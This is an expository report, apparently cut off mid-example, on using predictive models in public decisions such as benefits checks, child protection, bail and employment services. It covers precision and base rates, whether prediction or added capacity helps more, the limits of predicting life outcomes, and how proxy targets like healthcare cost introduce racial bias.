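# Predictive systems in high-stakes public decisions: defining the problem, fitting the system into the work, and governing its use

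## How a public agency comes to decide with a prediction

A predictive system in public administration consists of a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates an outcome for a person or case, and the procedure an agency follows to act on that estimate. The outcome may be a missed court date, a further report of child neglect, an overpaid benefit or a year without work. The definition includes the procedure because the same model has quite different effects depending on whether a high score moves a file up a queue or stops a payment. Agencies mostly turn to these systems when staff cannot look closely at everyone and must choose whom to look at first.

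Much of the software in a benefits office applies written rules and makes no predictions. For example, a program may refuse every household with an income above the legal limit, and anyone who has the rule and the income figure can check the result. To build a predictive model, developers instead collect past cases with known outcomes, and an algorithm finds the pattern in the recorded facts that best reproduces those outcomes. *Bridging the Gap* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, 2023), a review of machine learning in public decisions, also distinguishes manually encoded rules from patterns learned from historical data. A faulty rule makes the same mistake about every household in the same position until someone corrects it, while a predictive model errs about some individuals even when it works as designed.

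Real products often combine AI with rules. Michigan's tool for reviewing food-assistance cases uses both AI and rules-based indicators, according to Blake's Newsweek article *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*.

### One claim, from recorded facts to outcome

When a household applies for food assistance, the agency holds some recorded facts about it, X, which are the number of people, the declared earnings, the wages reported by employers and the date of the last change of address. From X, a model computes a risk score R, which estimates P(Y = 1 | X), the probability that the claim contains an error given those facts. The outcome Y is 1 if the claim is wrong and 0 if it is right. An official then makes a decision D, such as paying the claim as it stands, asking for payslips or correcting the amount. The agency usually sets a cut-off score above which officials are supposed to check the claim,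 but R does not have to determine D. For example, a caseworker who knows that a certain employer always reports its wages a month late may let a claim above the cut-off through.

The agency learns whether a claim was correct only if its decision led somebody to check. If it records unchecked claims as correct, some of those records will be wrong, and the next version of the model will be trained on them.

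In many fields, the decision D also changes the outcome Y. A jobseeker whom the employment office sends on a training course may find work because of the course, so a forecast of long-term unemployment depends partly on what the office does next. By contrast, a food-assistance claim is right or wrong before anyone scores it, and the caseworker can only find out which.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose 10,000 claims come in and 2% of them, or 200, are wrong. That 2% is the base rate. The model flags every claim that scores above the cut-off. At this cut-off, it flags 80% of the wrong claims and 5% of the correct ones.

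| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Correct claims | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

The 490 correct claims with a flag are false positives, and the 40 wrong claims without one are false negatives. Recall, the share of wrong claims that the model catches, is 160 out of 200, or 80%. Precision, the share of flagged claims that really are wrong, is 160 out of 650, or about 25%. Someone who has heard only the 80% and the 5% may well expect a much higher figure. The low precision comes from the base rate, since 5% of a very large group can outnumber 80% of a very small one. In general:

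precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The false positive rate is the share of correct claims that the model flags, here 5%. If 10% of claims were wrong instead of 2%, and nothing else changed, precision would rise to 64%. So precision measured in one office may not hold in another, even if the model separates correct claims from wrong ones equally well in both.

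Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a model when the outcome is rare. The model in the table sorts 94.7% of claims correctly, but a program that flagged nothing would sort 98% correctly.

Moving the cut-off trades one kind of error for the other. Suppose a higher cut-off catches 60% of the wrong claims and flags 2% of the correct ones. Staff then have 316 claims to check instead of 650, and precision rises to 38%, but the number of wrong claims missed doubles from 40 to 80.

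Calibration is a separate property. A model is calibrated if its scores match the observed frequencies, so about a quarter of the claims scored 0.25 should prove wrong. A caseworker can read a calibrated score as a probability, but calibration alone does not make a model useful. If 200 of 10,000 claims were wrong, a model that scored every claim 0.02 would be calibrated overall but would not help anyone choose which claims to check.

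The harm from a false positive depends on D. The 490 households lose some time if a flag leads to a request for payslips, but they stand accused of fraud if it counts as a finding. Michigan's unemployment fraud system, MiDAS, was close to the second case, and it wrongly accused about 40,000 people in its first two years. Blake cites a state review of 22,000 of its fraud determinations in which 93% involved no fraud, a precision of 7%. Precision applies to any system that sorts cases, whether or not it learned from data.

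### Why public use differs from commercial use

People often cannot leave a public agency the way they can cancel a streaming service, where a misjudgment of their taste wastes only a little of their evening. The 490 households with correct claims cannot take their application to a competing food-assistance office, and a defendant cannot choose another court. A family that a neighbour reports to a child-abuse hotline never applied for anything in the first place.

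The state also owes people reasons for its decisions. An official who cuts a household's benefit is using a legal power, and must be able to name the fact about that household that justified the cut. A risk score doesn't provide such a fact, because a score of 0.25 means only that about one in four claims with similar records proved wrong. The score may be a good reason to check the household's payslips, and the payslips may then give the official a reason to change the amount.

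Some private decisions resemble public ones. Someone who needs a mortgage can hardly avoid credit scoring, and US law requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. But a firm can judge its model by return on investment, as Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues point out, whereas agencies pursue health, welfare and education, which are much harder to measure.

### Where agencies use such systems in late 2026

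The evidence on current use is uneven, and it is best for child protection and benefits in the United States.

- **Child protection:** ten US jurisdictions won federal grants in 2026 to pilot predictive tools.
- **Benefits:** several US states use or are buying AI to find errors in food assistance, and the UK has run a trial on claims for Universal Credit, its main working-age benefit.
- **Health:** Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, has brought AI into the advance approval of some treatments through a programme named WISeR.
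- **Courts:** risk prediction for bail decisions is the standard example in the research literature.
- **Employment services:** Austria's public employment service used a model to sort jobseekers into three groups by their risk of long-term unemployment.
- **Schools:** public schools have used early warning systems to pick out pupils at risk.

The examples for courts, employment services and schools come from Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, who draw on studies published between 2015 and 2023. Those studies show that agencies have used or tried such systems, but they don't show whether any particular system is still in use.

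The child protection money comes from the Administration for Children and Families (ACF), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services. ACF (2026) announced $6 million on May 28, arguing that models could help agencies divert low-risk families from the system and respond faster to high-risk cases. *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), ACF's call for applications, offered ten awards of $400,000 to $600,000 for three-year projects. The favoured uses included informing hotline intake decisions, flagging high-risk investigations, managing staff workloads and matching children with foster families. Applicants also had to plan how they would recalibrate the model over time, how they would set and review risk thresholds, and when staff could override them.

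ACF justifies the programme partly by pointing to weaknesses in current practice. According to the notice, growing evidence suggests that many of the manual risk assessment tools now in use predict poorly, and professional judgment alone is prone to error, particularly in agencies with high turnover and large caseloads. These weaknesses are a reason to test something else, but they don't show that a model does better, and the notice already describes the recipients as a "proving ground" for replication across the country.

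The Administration for Children and Families (ACF) received 21 applications to test predictive analytics in child welfare, according to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*. It chose Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation, and expected the pilots to begin on September 30. Alex Adams, the ACF official in charge, described the projects as "decision support, not decision making". StateScoop reports that only a handful of child welfare agencies have adopted the technology so far, so ten pilots are a sizeable addition.

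In food assistance, the push to use predictions comes from a change in who pays for benefits. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps roughly 36 million Americans buy food, and until now the federal government has covered the full cost of the benefits. Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending law, most states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will eventually have to cover 5, 10 or 15% of that cost. The national rate in fiscal year 2025 was 10.62%. The rate does not measure fraud, because it includes both underpayments and overpayments and most of the errors are unintentional. One expert Blake interviewed pointed out that it also leaves out eligible people whom a state wrongly turned away. A state could therefore improve its rate while an eligible family received no benefits.

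Nevada has the clearest example of a predictive system as defined above. The state spent about $1 million on a product from the software company SAS that gives potential errors a risk score, and caseworkers start with the most likely ones. SAS reported that the product helped caseworkers find $130,000 in monthly overpayments during its first two months, and the state denies that it has led to wrongful denials or delays. Michigan's tool, MiCARA, carried out 17,500 reviews within three months, each before the state approved the case. Michigan officials have not disclosed how often it flags a case wrongly.

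Dollar sums and review counts leave most of the table above blank. An agency cannot calculate precision without the number of flags and the number that proved correct, or recall without checking some unflagged cases. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reports that the American Civil Liberties Union has asked Michigan for this kind of evidence, in particular whether the tool makes more mistakes on complicated applications or on those from people who speak English as a second language. Marketplace calls the states' systems "untested". Advocates quoted in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) see little evidence of safeguards.

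Critics can also draw conclusions that the data don't support. Florida's legislature set aside $4 million for a vendor to find and correct wrong eligibility decisions with machine learning. The state signed the contract on September 11, but the available error rates run only to May 2026, so they can't show whether the vendor's work helped or hurt. WLRN's *Florida SNAP error rates are on the rise* (2026) nevertheless suggests that the effort increased errors, because the state's rate rose from 14.49% to 14.61%.

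### Where models and public decisions come apart

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues describe five mismatches between the assumptions of standard machine learning and how public agencies make decisions. The first three concern the data that go into a model, and the last two concern how agencies use its output.

1. **Distribution shift:** the people or conditions a model meets in use differ from those in its training data, as when a labour market changes after the developers have collected their records.
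2. **Label bias:** the recorded outcome is a proxy for the one the agency cares about, such as arrests in place of crimes.
3. **Past decision-making:** earlier decisions shaped the recorded outcomes, so jobseekers who used to get extra help look less at risk than they would be without it.
4. **Competing objectives and constraints:** the model estimates one quantity, while the agency has to weigh several, such as cost and fairness, within a fixed budget.
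5. **Human-in-the-loop:** an official stands between the score and the decision, and may lean on the score too heavily or disregard it.

In the notation above, the problems lie in the link between X and Y, the way Y is recorded, the effect of past decisions D on Y, the narrowness of R, and the step from R to D. Making a model more accurate in the usual sense, so that it fits its training records better, fixes none of these problems. This list is based on arguments in the literature and doesn't include estimates of how often each mismatch does harm.

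### Problem formalization, integration and governance

The mismatches are mostly technical. A broader frame, which also covers institutions and politics, dates back to "Prediction in Practice", a two-day workshop held at Cornell Tech in New York in June 2019. Two Cornell research initiatives and the organisation Upturn brought together scholars from fields including computer science, social work and law, and people who had built or run algorithmic systems in the public sector. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a long-running project at Stanford University, helped fund the workshop. AI100's 2021 report covered the topic in *How are AI-driven predictions made in high-stakes public contexts*, which grouped the issues under three headings.

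Problem formalization means turning a policy aim into a defined prediction task, with a target, a population and a decision. Small differences in the definition matter a great deal. For example, an agency that gives permanent housing to those in greatest "need" will house different people if it defines need as the likelihood of future public assistance than if it defines need as the likelihood of a return to homeless services. Integration means fitting the system into an agency's existing staff, rules, incentives and routines. AI100 uses this word instead of "deployment", which suggests a finished product that works in any agency, and stresses that judges, caseworkers and police officers shape what a system does. Governance means the rules on who may use which data, how agencies buy systems, who audits them, and whether a model should have an expiry date.

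The frame is a set of questions that experienced people thought worth asking, and nobody has tested whether agencies that ask them get better results. Its headings also overlap. A cut-off, for instance, is part of the task definition, but the number of caseworkers limits where it can be set, and somebody has to be accountable for it. The frame does provide an order of work, which starts before there is any model to discuss. AI100 warns against assuming that a technical intervention is warranted.

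## Deciding whether a prediction would help at all

Before commissioning a model, an agency needs to find out what the programme is for, whether staff can offer anything that works, how they choose cases now, and what else the same money would buy. It makes sense to ask in that order, because if staff have nothing useful to offer the people selected, the agency doesn't need to know how well a model could select them.

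### The aim and the action

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) recommends drawing a programme logic model, a diagram that links an organisation's resources to its activities, and its activities to the outcomes it wants. For bail, the resources include court staff and criminal records, the activities are decisions to release, supervise or detain, and the outcomes are court attendance and public safety. A risk score can affect these outcomes only if it changes one of those decisions.

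The diagram may also show a more direct way to achieve the aim. A court that wants defendants to turn up could predict who will stay away and detain them, or it could remind everyone of the date, which requires no prediction. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which simple reminders reduced missed appearances.

Sometimes the aim is sound but the action that should follow the prediction is missing or weak. An observational study of Wisconsin's dropout warning system, cited by Liu and colleagues, suggested that the system had little or no effect on students. Scarcity causes a similar problem. When housing is scarce, a better ranking may change who gets a home, but it doesn't add any homes. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) reports that homelessness services in North America increasingly use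 predictive risk algorithms to decide who gets housing support first.

### Umbrellas and rain dances

Even with a good action available, an agency may need to know more than who is at risk. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, illustrate this with two decisions about rain. An official deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain. A commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella only needs to know how likely rain is, because the umbrella does not affect the weather and its benefit in the rain is obvious.

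The distinction can be written as a formula. Let X₀ be the action, Y the outcome and π the payoff to the decision-maker. Then:

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the direct benefit of acting. It depends on Y, as the benefit of an umbrella depends on whether it rains, so estimating it requires a prediction. The term ∂Y/∂X₀ is the effect of the action on the outcome, and estimating it requires causal evidence, such as an experiment. A prediction is enough to decide whether to carry an umbrella, because carrying one doesn't affect whether it rains (∂Y/∂X₀ is zero). Prediction doesn't help with deciding whether to do a rain dance, because the dance has no direct benefit (∂π/∂X₀ is zero) and is only useful if it causes rain.

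Checking a food-assistance claim is close to the umbrella case, because the check doesn't affect whether the claim was right. Sending a jobseeker on a course is more like the rain dance, because the course is meant to change the outcome.

The main example in Kleinberg and colleagues' paper is hip and knee replacement under Medicare. The operation is painful and recovery takes months, so it is futile for a patient who dies soon afterwards. They trained a model on 65,395 patients who had the operation in 2010 and tested it on another 32,695. About 4.2% of all patients died between one and twelve months after surgery, compared with 24.2% of the tenth with the highest predicted risk. In a simulation, they gave that riskiest tenth's operations to other eligible patients of ordinary risk. Across Medicare, this would avert 10,512 futile operations and redirect $158 million a year. It would also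 postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived, or nearly four for every futile operation averted.

Wang and colleagues dispute that this is an umbrella problem. The model estimates who will die, not who would gain most from a new hip, and patients may differ in how much they value the relief or how much risk they will accept for it. Kleinberg and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They checked whether high-risk patients seemed to need the operation more, and found that visits for joint pain, physical therapy and joint injections did not vary significantly with predicted risk. This finding gives some reassurance about need, but only indirect evidence about benefit.

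The two groups also disagree about how common umbrella problems are. Kleinberg and colleagues think there are many, including targeting health inspections and deciding bail. Wang and colleagues report that they have not encountered a problem in which the best intervention could be found without causal modelling. An agency only has to settle the question for its own problem. If its action changes the outcome it predicts, or if people at equal risk would not benefit about equally, it has to estimate treatment effects as well as risk.

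### What the model would replace

Johnson and Zhang (2022), in *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?*, argue that an algorithm in social services should usually be compared with the method an agency would use to choose whom to help if it had no algorithm. They call this method the bureaucratic counterfactual. Debates about algorithms often use human judgment as the comparison instead. In American social policy, the bureaucratic counterfactual is mostly a set of rules, which Johnson and Zhang call categorical prioritization. Officials decide which attributes should give people priority, divide continuous measures such as income into categories, and choose by hand how the categories determine a person's place in the queue. Johnson and Zhang studied this in waiting lists for housing vouchers and in formulas for school funding.

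These rules have faults of their own. As Liu and colleagues summarise them, the housing priorities mix ideas about who deserves help with a preference for local people and a concern for health, and nobody has tied the mix to a particular housing outcome. The local organisations that ration vouchers have discretion over whom to favour, which *Hierarchies in the Decentralized Welfare State* (Zhang and Johnson, 2023) examines in detail. A well-organised group may win priority for its members. An income threshold treats a household one dollar above the line quite differently from one a dollar below it. Johnson and Zhang conclude that researchers have neglected both the drawbacks of such rules and the potential of predictive algorithms to narrow inequalities.

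Wang and colleagues find the analysis insightful but doubt that the faults are inevitable. An agency could test its rules, although testing is slow and expensive. It could also replace crude categories with a short numerical formula that staff can work out by hand. Such formulas have matched the accuracy of machine learning on a range of tasks.

Rules can also be based on reasons that a predicted outcome leaves out. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce in the United States, the authorities put healthcare workers near the front of the line, partly because of their risk and partly to recognize the danger they had accepted for others. People could understand the order, argue about it and estimate when their turn would come. They would have had much less basis for arguing about a ranking by predicted risk of death.

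The current method that a model should be compared with varies by field. In bail it is a judge's discretion, in housing a priority list, and in child protection often a manual risk tool plus professional judgment. To find out whether a model is an improvement, an agency should apply both the model and its current method to the same past cases and compare which cases each would have picked out.

### What else the money would buy

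The cost of a predictive system includes much more than the software. Liu and colleagues use the term "total cost of ownership" for the resources an organisation spends on developing, buying and maintaining the system, which it could have spent on other changes to the programme. Nevada, for example, could have spent its $1 million on more caseworkers.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) makes the strongest case for spending on algorithms. It calculates the marginal value of public funds, the benefit to the public for each dollar of net cost to the government, for algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education. Every value was infinite, meaning that the public gained at no net cost to the government. But the paper explicitly declines to conclude that governments should scale up these interventions, and calls for more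 research and careful evaluation. High returns in selected cases are a good reason to test another system, but not to assume that it will pay for itself.

### Better predictions or more capacity

Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, give agencies a way to compare one alternative directly. Suppose an employment office wants to find the jobseekers who will do worst, and it can only interview some of them. It could pay for a better model or for more interviews. Three numbers describe its position:

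- Capacity, α, is the share of the population that the office can screen.
- The target share, β, is the share that counts as worst-off.
- R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the model explains. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that does no better than giving everyone the average.

The office ranks everyone by predicted outcome and screens the bottom α. If outcomes and prediction errors both follow a normal distribution, and the errors are independent of the predictions, the share of the worst-off that it finds is:

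V(α, β, R²) = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); ρ) / β, where ρ = √R²

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a cut-off on the standard bell curve, so 20% becomes −0.84. Φ₂ gives the probability that a person's predicted and actual outcomes, which are normally distributed with correlation ρ, both fall below their cut-offs. Dividing by β turns the share of the population that is both screened and worst-off into the share of the worst-off who are screened.

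A hypothetical office has 10,000 jobseekers, of whom 2,000 count as worst-off, and enough staff to interview 2,000. Its model has an R² of 0.25, so ρ is 0.5. The probability that a jobseeker falls below both cut-offs is about 0.087, and dividing by 0.2 gives 0.436. The table compares this starting point with two improvements. Its figures are calculated from the formula, not from a real office's results.

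| | Capacity | R² | Share of worst-off found | People found, out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 0.25 | 43.6% | about 870 |
| More interviews | 40% | 0.25 | 69.0% | about 1,380 |
| Better model | 20% | 0.45 | 54.4% | about 1,090 |

The prediction-access ratio divides the gain from extra capacity by the gain from better prediction. Here it is 25.4 percentage points over 10.8, or about 2.4. The office should expand capacity if:

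cost of extra capacity / cost of better prediction < prediction-access ratio

If the extra 2,000 interviews cost €200,000, for instance, the better model is the better buy only if it costs less than about €85,000.

The ratio depends heavily on the starting point. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues describe prediction as a "first and last-mile effort". Going from no model to a modest one brings a large gain, and so does perfecting an almost perfect model when capacity matches the target share. In between, adding capacity usually helps more than improving the model. They prove that, before costs are considered, a small increase in capacity helps more than an equal improvement in prediction whenever R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the target share is between 3% and 50%, and capacity is no larger than the target share. When capacity is tiny compared with need, the advantage of adding capacity can become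 enormous.

### The German jobseekers

The three researchers then tried the method on German administrative records, which cover 274,515 jobseekers and 553,980 spells of unemployment that began between 2010 and 2015. They trained a model to predict how many days a newly registered jobseeker would stay unemployed, capped at 24 months. They used data from 2010 and 2011 for training and data from 2015 for testing, so the model had to predict for people who registered later, as it would in real use. About 15% of the spells lasted more than a year, the German legal definition of long-term unemployment.

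The model was useful despite an R² of only 0.15. An office that screened the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells would have found 28% of the long-term unemployed, compared with 10% if it had chosen at random. Screening 25% would have found 56%, compared with 25% at random. To find at least three-quarters of the target group, the office needed to screen a share of jobseekers about 25 percentage points larger than the group's share. Under the German definition, which puts 15% of jobseekers in the target group, that means screening roughly 40%.

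A decision tree only four questions deep, which fits on a sheet of paper, had an R² 5% lower than the full model's and found between 1% and 8% fewer of the worst-off, depending on capacity. An office could make up the difference with some extra screening, and its caseworkers could explain the result.

The bell curves matter less than one might fear, since the German data don't follow them and the main patterns still held. Other assumptions matter more:

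- The model counts people found, not people helped. If the interview leads nowhere, finding 69% of the worst-off is worth no more than finding 44%.
- It treats a false positive as harmless. In the example, doubling capacity lowers precision from about 44% to 35%. This may be acceptable for an offer of job counselling, but it would not be for a child-abuse investigation.
- It assumes that a better model is available at some price. To simulate one, the researchers shrank the German model's errors uniformly. A real improvement might help with some groups and do nothing for others.

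### How predictable lives are

An R² of 0.45 may not be achievable. The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, in which hundreds of researchers submitted 160 models to predict six outcomes for 15-year-olds and their families from survey data collected since the children's birth. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that the best scores, on a scale like R², were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for a layoff in the household. The best entries did only modestly better than a linear regression with four variables chosen by an expert.

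The six outcomes might have been an unlucky selection. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested predictions of 484 outcomes at age 15 from the same survey, including health, schooling, income and friendships. The team had more than 15,000 features from birth to age nine and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. Some outcomes were much more predictable than others, but most were not very predictable. Even for the most predictable ones, the complex procedure typically improved little on an extremely simple benchmark. The results are provisional because the team has so far used only half of the sample and is keeping the other half for a final check.

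A survey of a few thousand families is small by the standards of machine learning, but a larger dataset does not always produce better predictions. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some used a survey of 1,382 people, and a smaller group used government registers covering about 6 million. The best register model identified 64% of those who had a child, and 55% of its positive predictions were right. For the best survey model, the figures were 66% and 91%. On the registers, a fine-tuned large language model and a transformer trained on life histories did slightly worse than an established method that combines many decision trees.

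Sivak and colleagues scored models with F1, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. On the survey data, the best model scored 0.76. A regression that used only people's answers about whether and when they wanted a child scored 0.64, and most of the competing models failed to beat it. A regression on age, education, partnership and a few other demographic facts scored only 0.25. Complex models sometimes beat simple ones by a wide margin, but a developer can exaggerate the gain by choosing a weak simple model for comparison. An agency should compare its candidate with the best simple rule it can think of, which may include asking people a direct question.

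Part of the remaining error can't be removed by improving the model. For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 families from a long-running study to find out why predictions of life outcomes fail. The preprint, *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), divides expected squared error into learning error and irreducible error. Learning error comes from an imperfect model, and better methods or more data can reduce it. Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among people whose recorded facts are identical, and only changing the task, for example by collecting different facts, can reduce it. Sivak and colleagues simulated the chance involved in conception and pregnancy and estimated that no survey model could score above roughly 0.86 to 0.94. The best one reached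 0.76, so this kind of chance explains only some of the shortfall.

Different information may improve predictions in some fields. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* reports success in predicting both from essays. The essays come from one group of people born in Britain in 1958, so it is unclear how well the result would apply to today's pupils, and even less clear how well it would apply to benefits office records.

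COMPAS is a commercial tool that courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of rearrest or of missing court. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. In the same study, a model with two features nearly matched COMPAS, which uses 137.

### Seven objections, and what they establish

Limited accuracy is one of seven objections that Wang and colleagues raise against what they call predictive optimization. By this they mean using machine learning to predict a person's future and then deciding about that person on the basis of the prediction. The definition leaves out the detection of errors in benefit claims, since an error is a present fact. It covers bail, child protection and school dropout. The objections are:

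1. Good predictions may not lead to good decisions. A student may be likely to drop out because the family is moving to another city, and tutoring won't change that.
2. The target is often a poor proxy, such as rearrest for reoffending.
3. Distribution shift is common. Some jurisdictions that use the Public Safety Assessment, an American pretrial tool, have less than a tenth of the violent reoffending found in its training data, so its thresholds recommend detaining too many people.
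4. Social outcomes are hard to predict with any method.
5. If two groups have different base rates, a calibrated model can't in general give both the same false positive rate, and no adjustment to the algorithm removes the conflict.
6. People need explanations and a working appeal, and providing these uses up some of the savings that justified the system.
7. People respond to being scored. A proposal to allocate kidneys by predicted years of life would have given younger patients a reason to neglect their own kidneys, and this was one reason for its rejection.

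Wang and colleagues selected eight prominent systems, including COMPAS and a child-protection tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and checked each for the seven flaws. They found at least partial evidence of every flaw in every system. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to answer the objections before an agency uses a system. At present, critics have to prove harm once a system is in use.

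The 56 combinations are weaker evidence than they appear. For more than half, the evidence is partial or circumstantial, sometimes drawn from a similar product or from Wang and colleagues' own analysis. They attribute this to secretive developers and a lack of research, which is plausible, but the size of each problem remains unknown. A flaw can be present in every system but serious in only some. The argument about the burden of proof still holds, because the developer and the agency have the data that would show how serious each problem is.

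Prediction may still help, because unaided people are also unreliable. Wang and colleagues grant that human judgment is noisy, costly and biased. The main evidence that predictions can improve on it is Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues' *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, which compares an algorithm's release decisions with those of judges in bail cases. They estimate that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, and significantly reduce the percentage of African-Americans and Hispanics in jail. They found similar results in a national dataset. They also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, and the results suggested that judges respond to noise as if it were signal.

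This is a serious answer to anyone who compares algorithms with an ideal judge. But it is an estimate of what would have happened if the algorithm's choices had replaced the judges', and real judges may ignore a score or misread it. The comparison is also specific to courts. A housing office that allocates vouchers by written priority categories can't justify a model by pointing to inconsistent judges.

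An agency that rejects a model can still change its present method. For scarce goods such as research grants, Wang and colleagues suggest partial lotteries, which give everyone who meets a minimum standard an equal chance. They doubt that lotteries suit bail decisions, where equal treatment matters more.

### Findings that should stop a project

A low R² is not a sufficient reason to stop, because the German model found nearly three times as many of the long-term unemployed as chance with an R² of 0.15. An agency should stop before commissioning a model if it finds any of the following:

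- Nobody can name what staff would do differently for a person with a high score, or there is no good evidence that the action works.
- A measure for everyone, such as a court reminder, would achieve the aim without sorting people.
- The agency has no record of how well its present method works. It should measure that first, or it will never know whether the model was an improvement.
- On past cases, a short rule picks out about as many of the right people as the model does at the same capacity.
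- For the same money, extra staff or places would reach more of the people the programme is for.
- The expected savings disappear once the budget includes explanations, corrections and appeals.

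## Choosing the outcome to predict

Once an agency decides that a prediction could help, it has to choose what the model will predict. The agency may want to help the families most in need, but no agency's database records need directly, so developers must choose an outcome that the database does record, such as an eviction, a hospital bill or a return to a shelter. This outcome is the target variable, and it is a proxy if it stands in for something else the agency cares about. Social scientists call a measure valid if it reflects the concept it is meant to measure. If the target is not a valid measure of need, a model can predict it very accurately and still pick the wrong people.

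### From a vague aim to a column of data

A textbook would have the agency define need first, then design a way to measure it, and only then collect data. Data scientists usually start from the records that already exist. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, followed one such project closely, during six months of fieldwork at a large American e-commerce company where one of them worked as a data scientist. A subsidiary sold car dealers the contact details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. Its manager wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads. The definition of quality then changed step by step:

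1. The business staff agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, which they took to mean that the person could get a loan.
2. Dealers had different approval rules, so the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to approve the loan. But few dealers shared their decisions, and the data scientists had too little to train on.
3. The team turned to credit scores, which weigh heavily in approvals. The company had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges, which overlapped from one supplier to the next.
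4. Market research and trade wisdom suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances. The task became sorting people into those above 500 and those below.

Many people had scores from 476 to 525, and for them the models did barely better than a coin flip. The company halted the project two months later. By then, an analyst was attributing the failure to how hard it was to tell one kind of low credit score from another, although the original problem had been lead quality.

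The definition of "quality" as a credit score above 500 came from a series of changes, each of which solved a practical problem left by the previous one. Passi and Barocas found that staff rarely considered the ethics of a change explicitly. In a public agency, this process would make it hard to say who chose the target or why.

In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, and found similar improvisation. The interviewees weighed a target's validity against how well a model could predict it, how simple it was to explain, what resources it required, and whether it would work elsewhere. They were much stricter about prediction than about validity. One went ahead with a project only if the model reached an AUROC of 0.7, meaning it would score a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen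 negative one at least 70% of the time. No one had a comparable threshold for validity, which takes several kinds of evidence to judge.

This imbalance pushes projects towards whatever is easy to predict. One interviewee who wanted to predict complications of diabetes first chose heart disease as the target. When that proved hard to predict, they switched to kidney function, which was closely related to the blood measurements already in the model. The new model's predictions may therefore have partly repeated information in its inputs. The interviewee accepted this because the project was only a demonstration of a method, but would have worried more about a model for use in a clinic.

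Another interviewee measured students' "work ethic" as the gap between their school grades and the grades expected from their test scores. This measure had some support, since students who scored low on it were more willing to copy homework, and the scores matched later dropout fairly well. But a student who works nights or looks after a sick parent could show the same gap.

Guerdan and colleagues recruited from their own professional networks, and Passi and Barocas studied a private firm, so neither study shows how often public agencies choose targets this way. Agencies have the same reasons to do so, because they too hold records collected for another purpose. A simple precaution is to keep a written log of every target the team considered, why it rejected the ones it didn't use, and who agreed.

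### When cost stood in for illness

The best-known case of a bad proxy comes from American healthcare. Many health systems use commercial software to find patients with complex needs for care management programmes, which give those patients extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used product of this kind. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

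The software automatically identified patients with scores at or above the 97th percentile for enrolment. It flagged those between the 55th and 96th percentiles for possible enrolment, depending on their doctor's advice, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. The researchers had the scores and health records of almost 50,000 patients, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

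Black patients had to be considerably sicker than white patients to get the same score. At the score that led to automatic identification, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8, according to a summary by NIHCM, an American healthcare foundation. NIHCM also reports that the Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and kidney disease.

Health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients because access to care is unequal. Suppose, with invented figures, that a year's care costs $2,000 per illness for people with good access and $1,583 for people with poor access. A patient with 3.8 illnesses and good access costs about $7,600, and so does a patient with 4.8 illnesses and poor access. A model that predicted cost perfectly would give both patients the same score, even though the second has one more illness.

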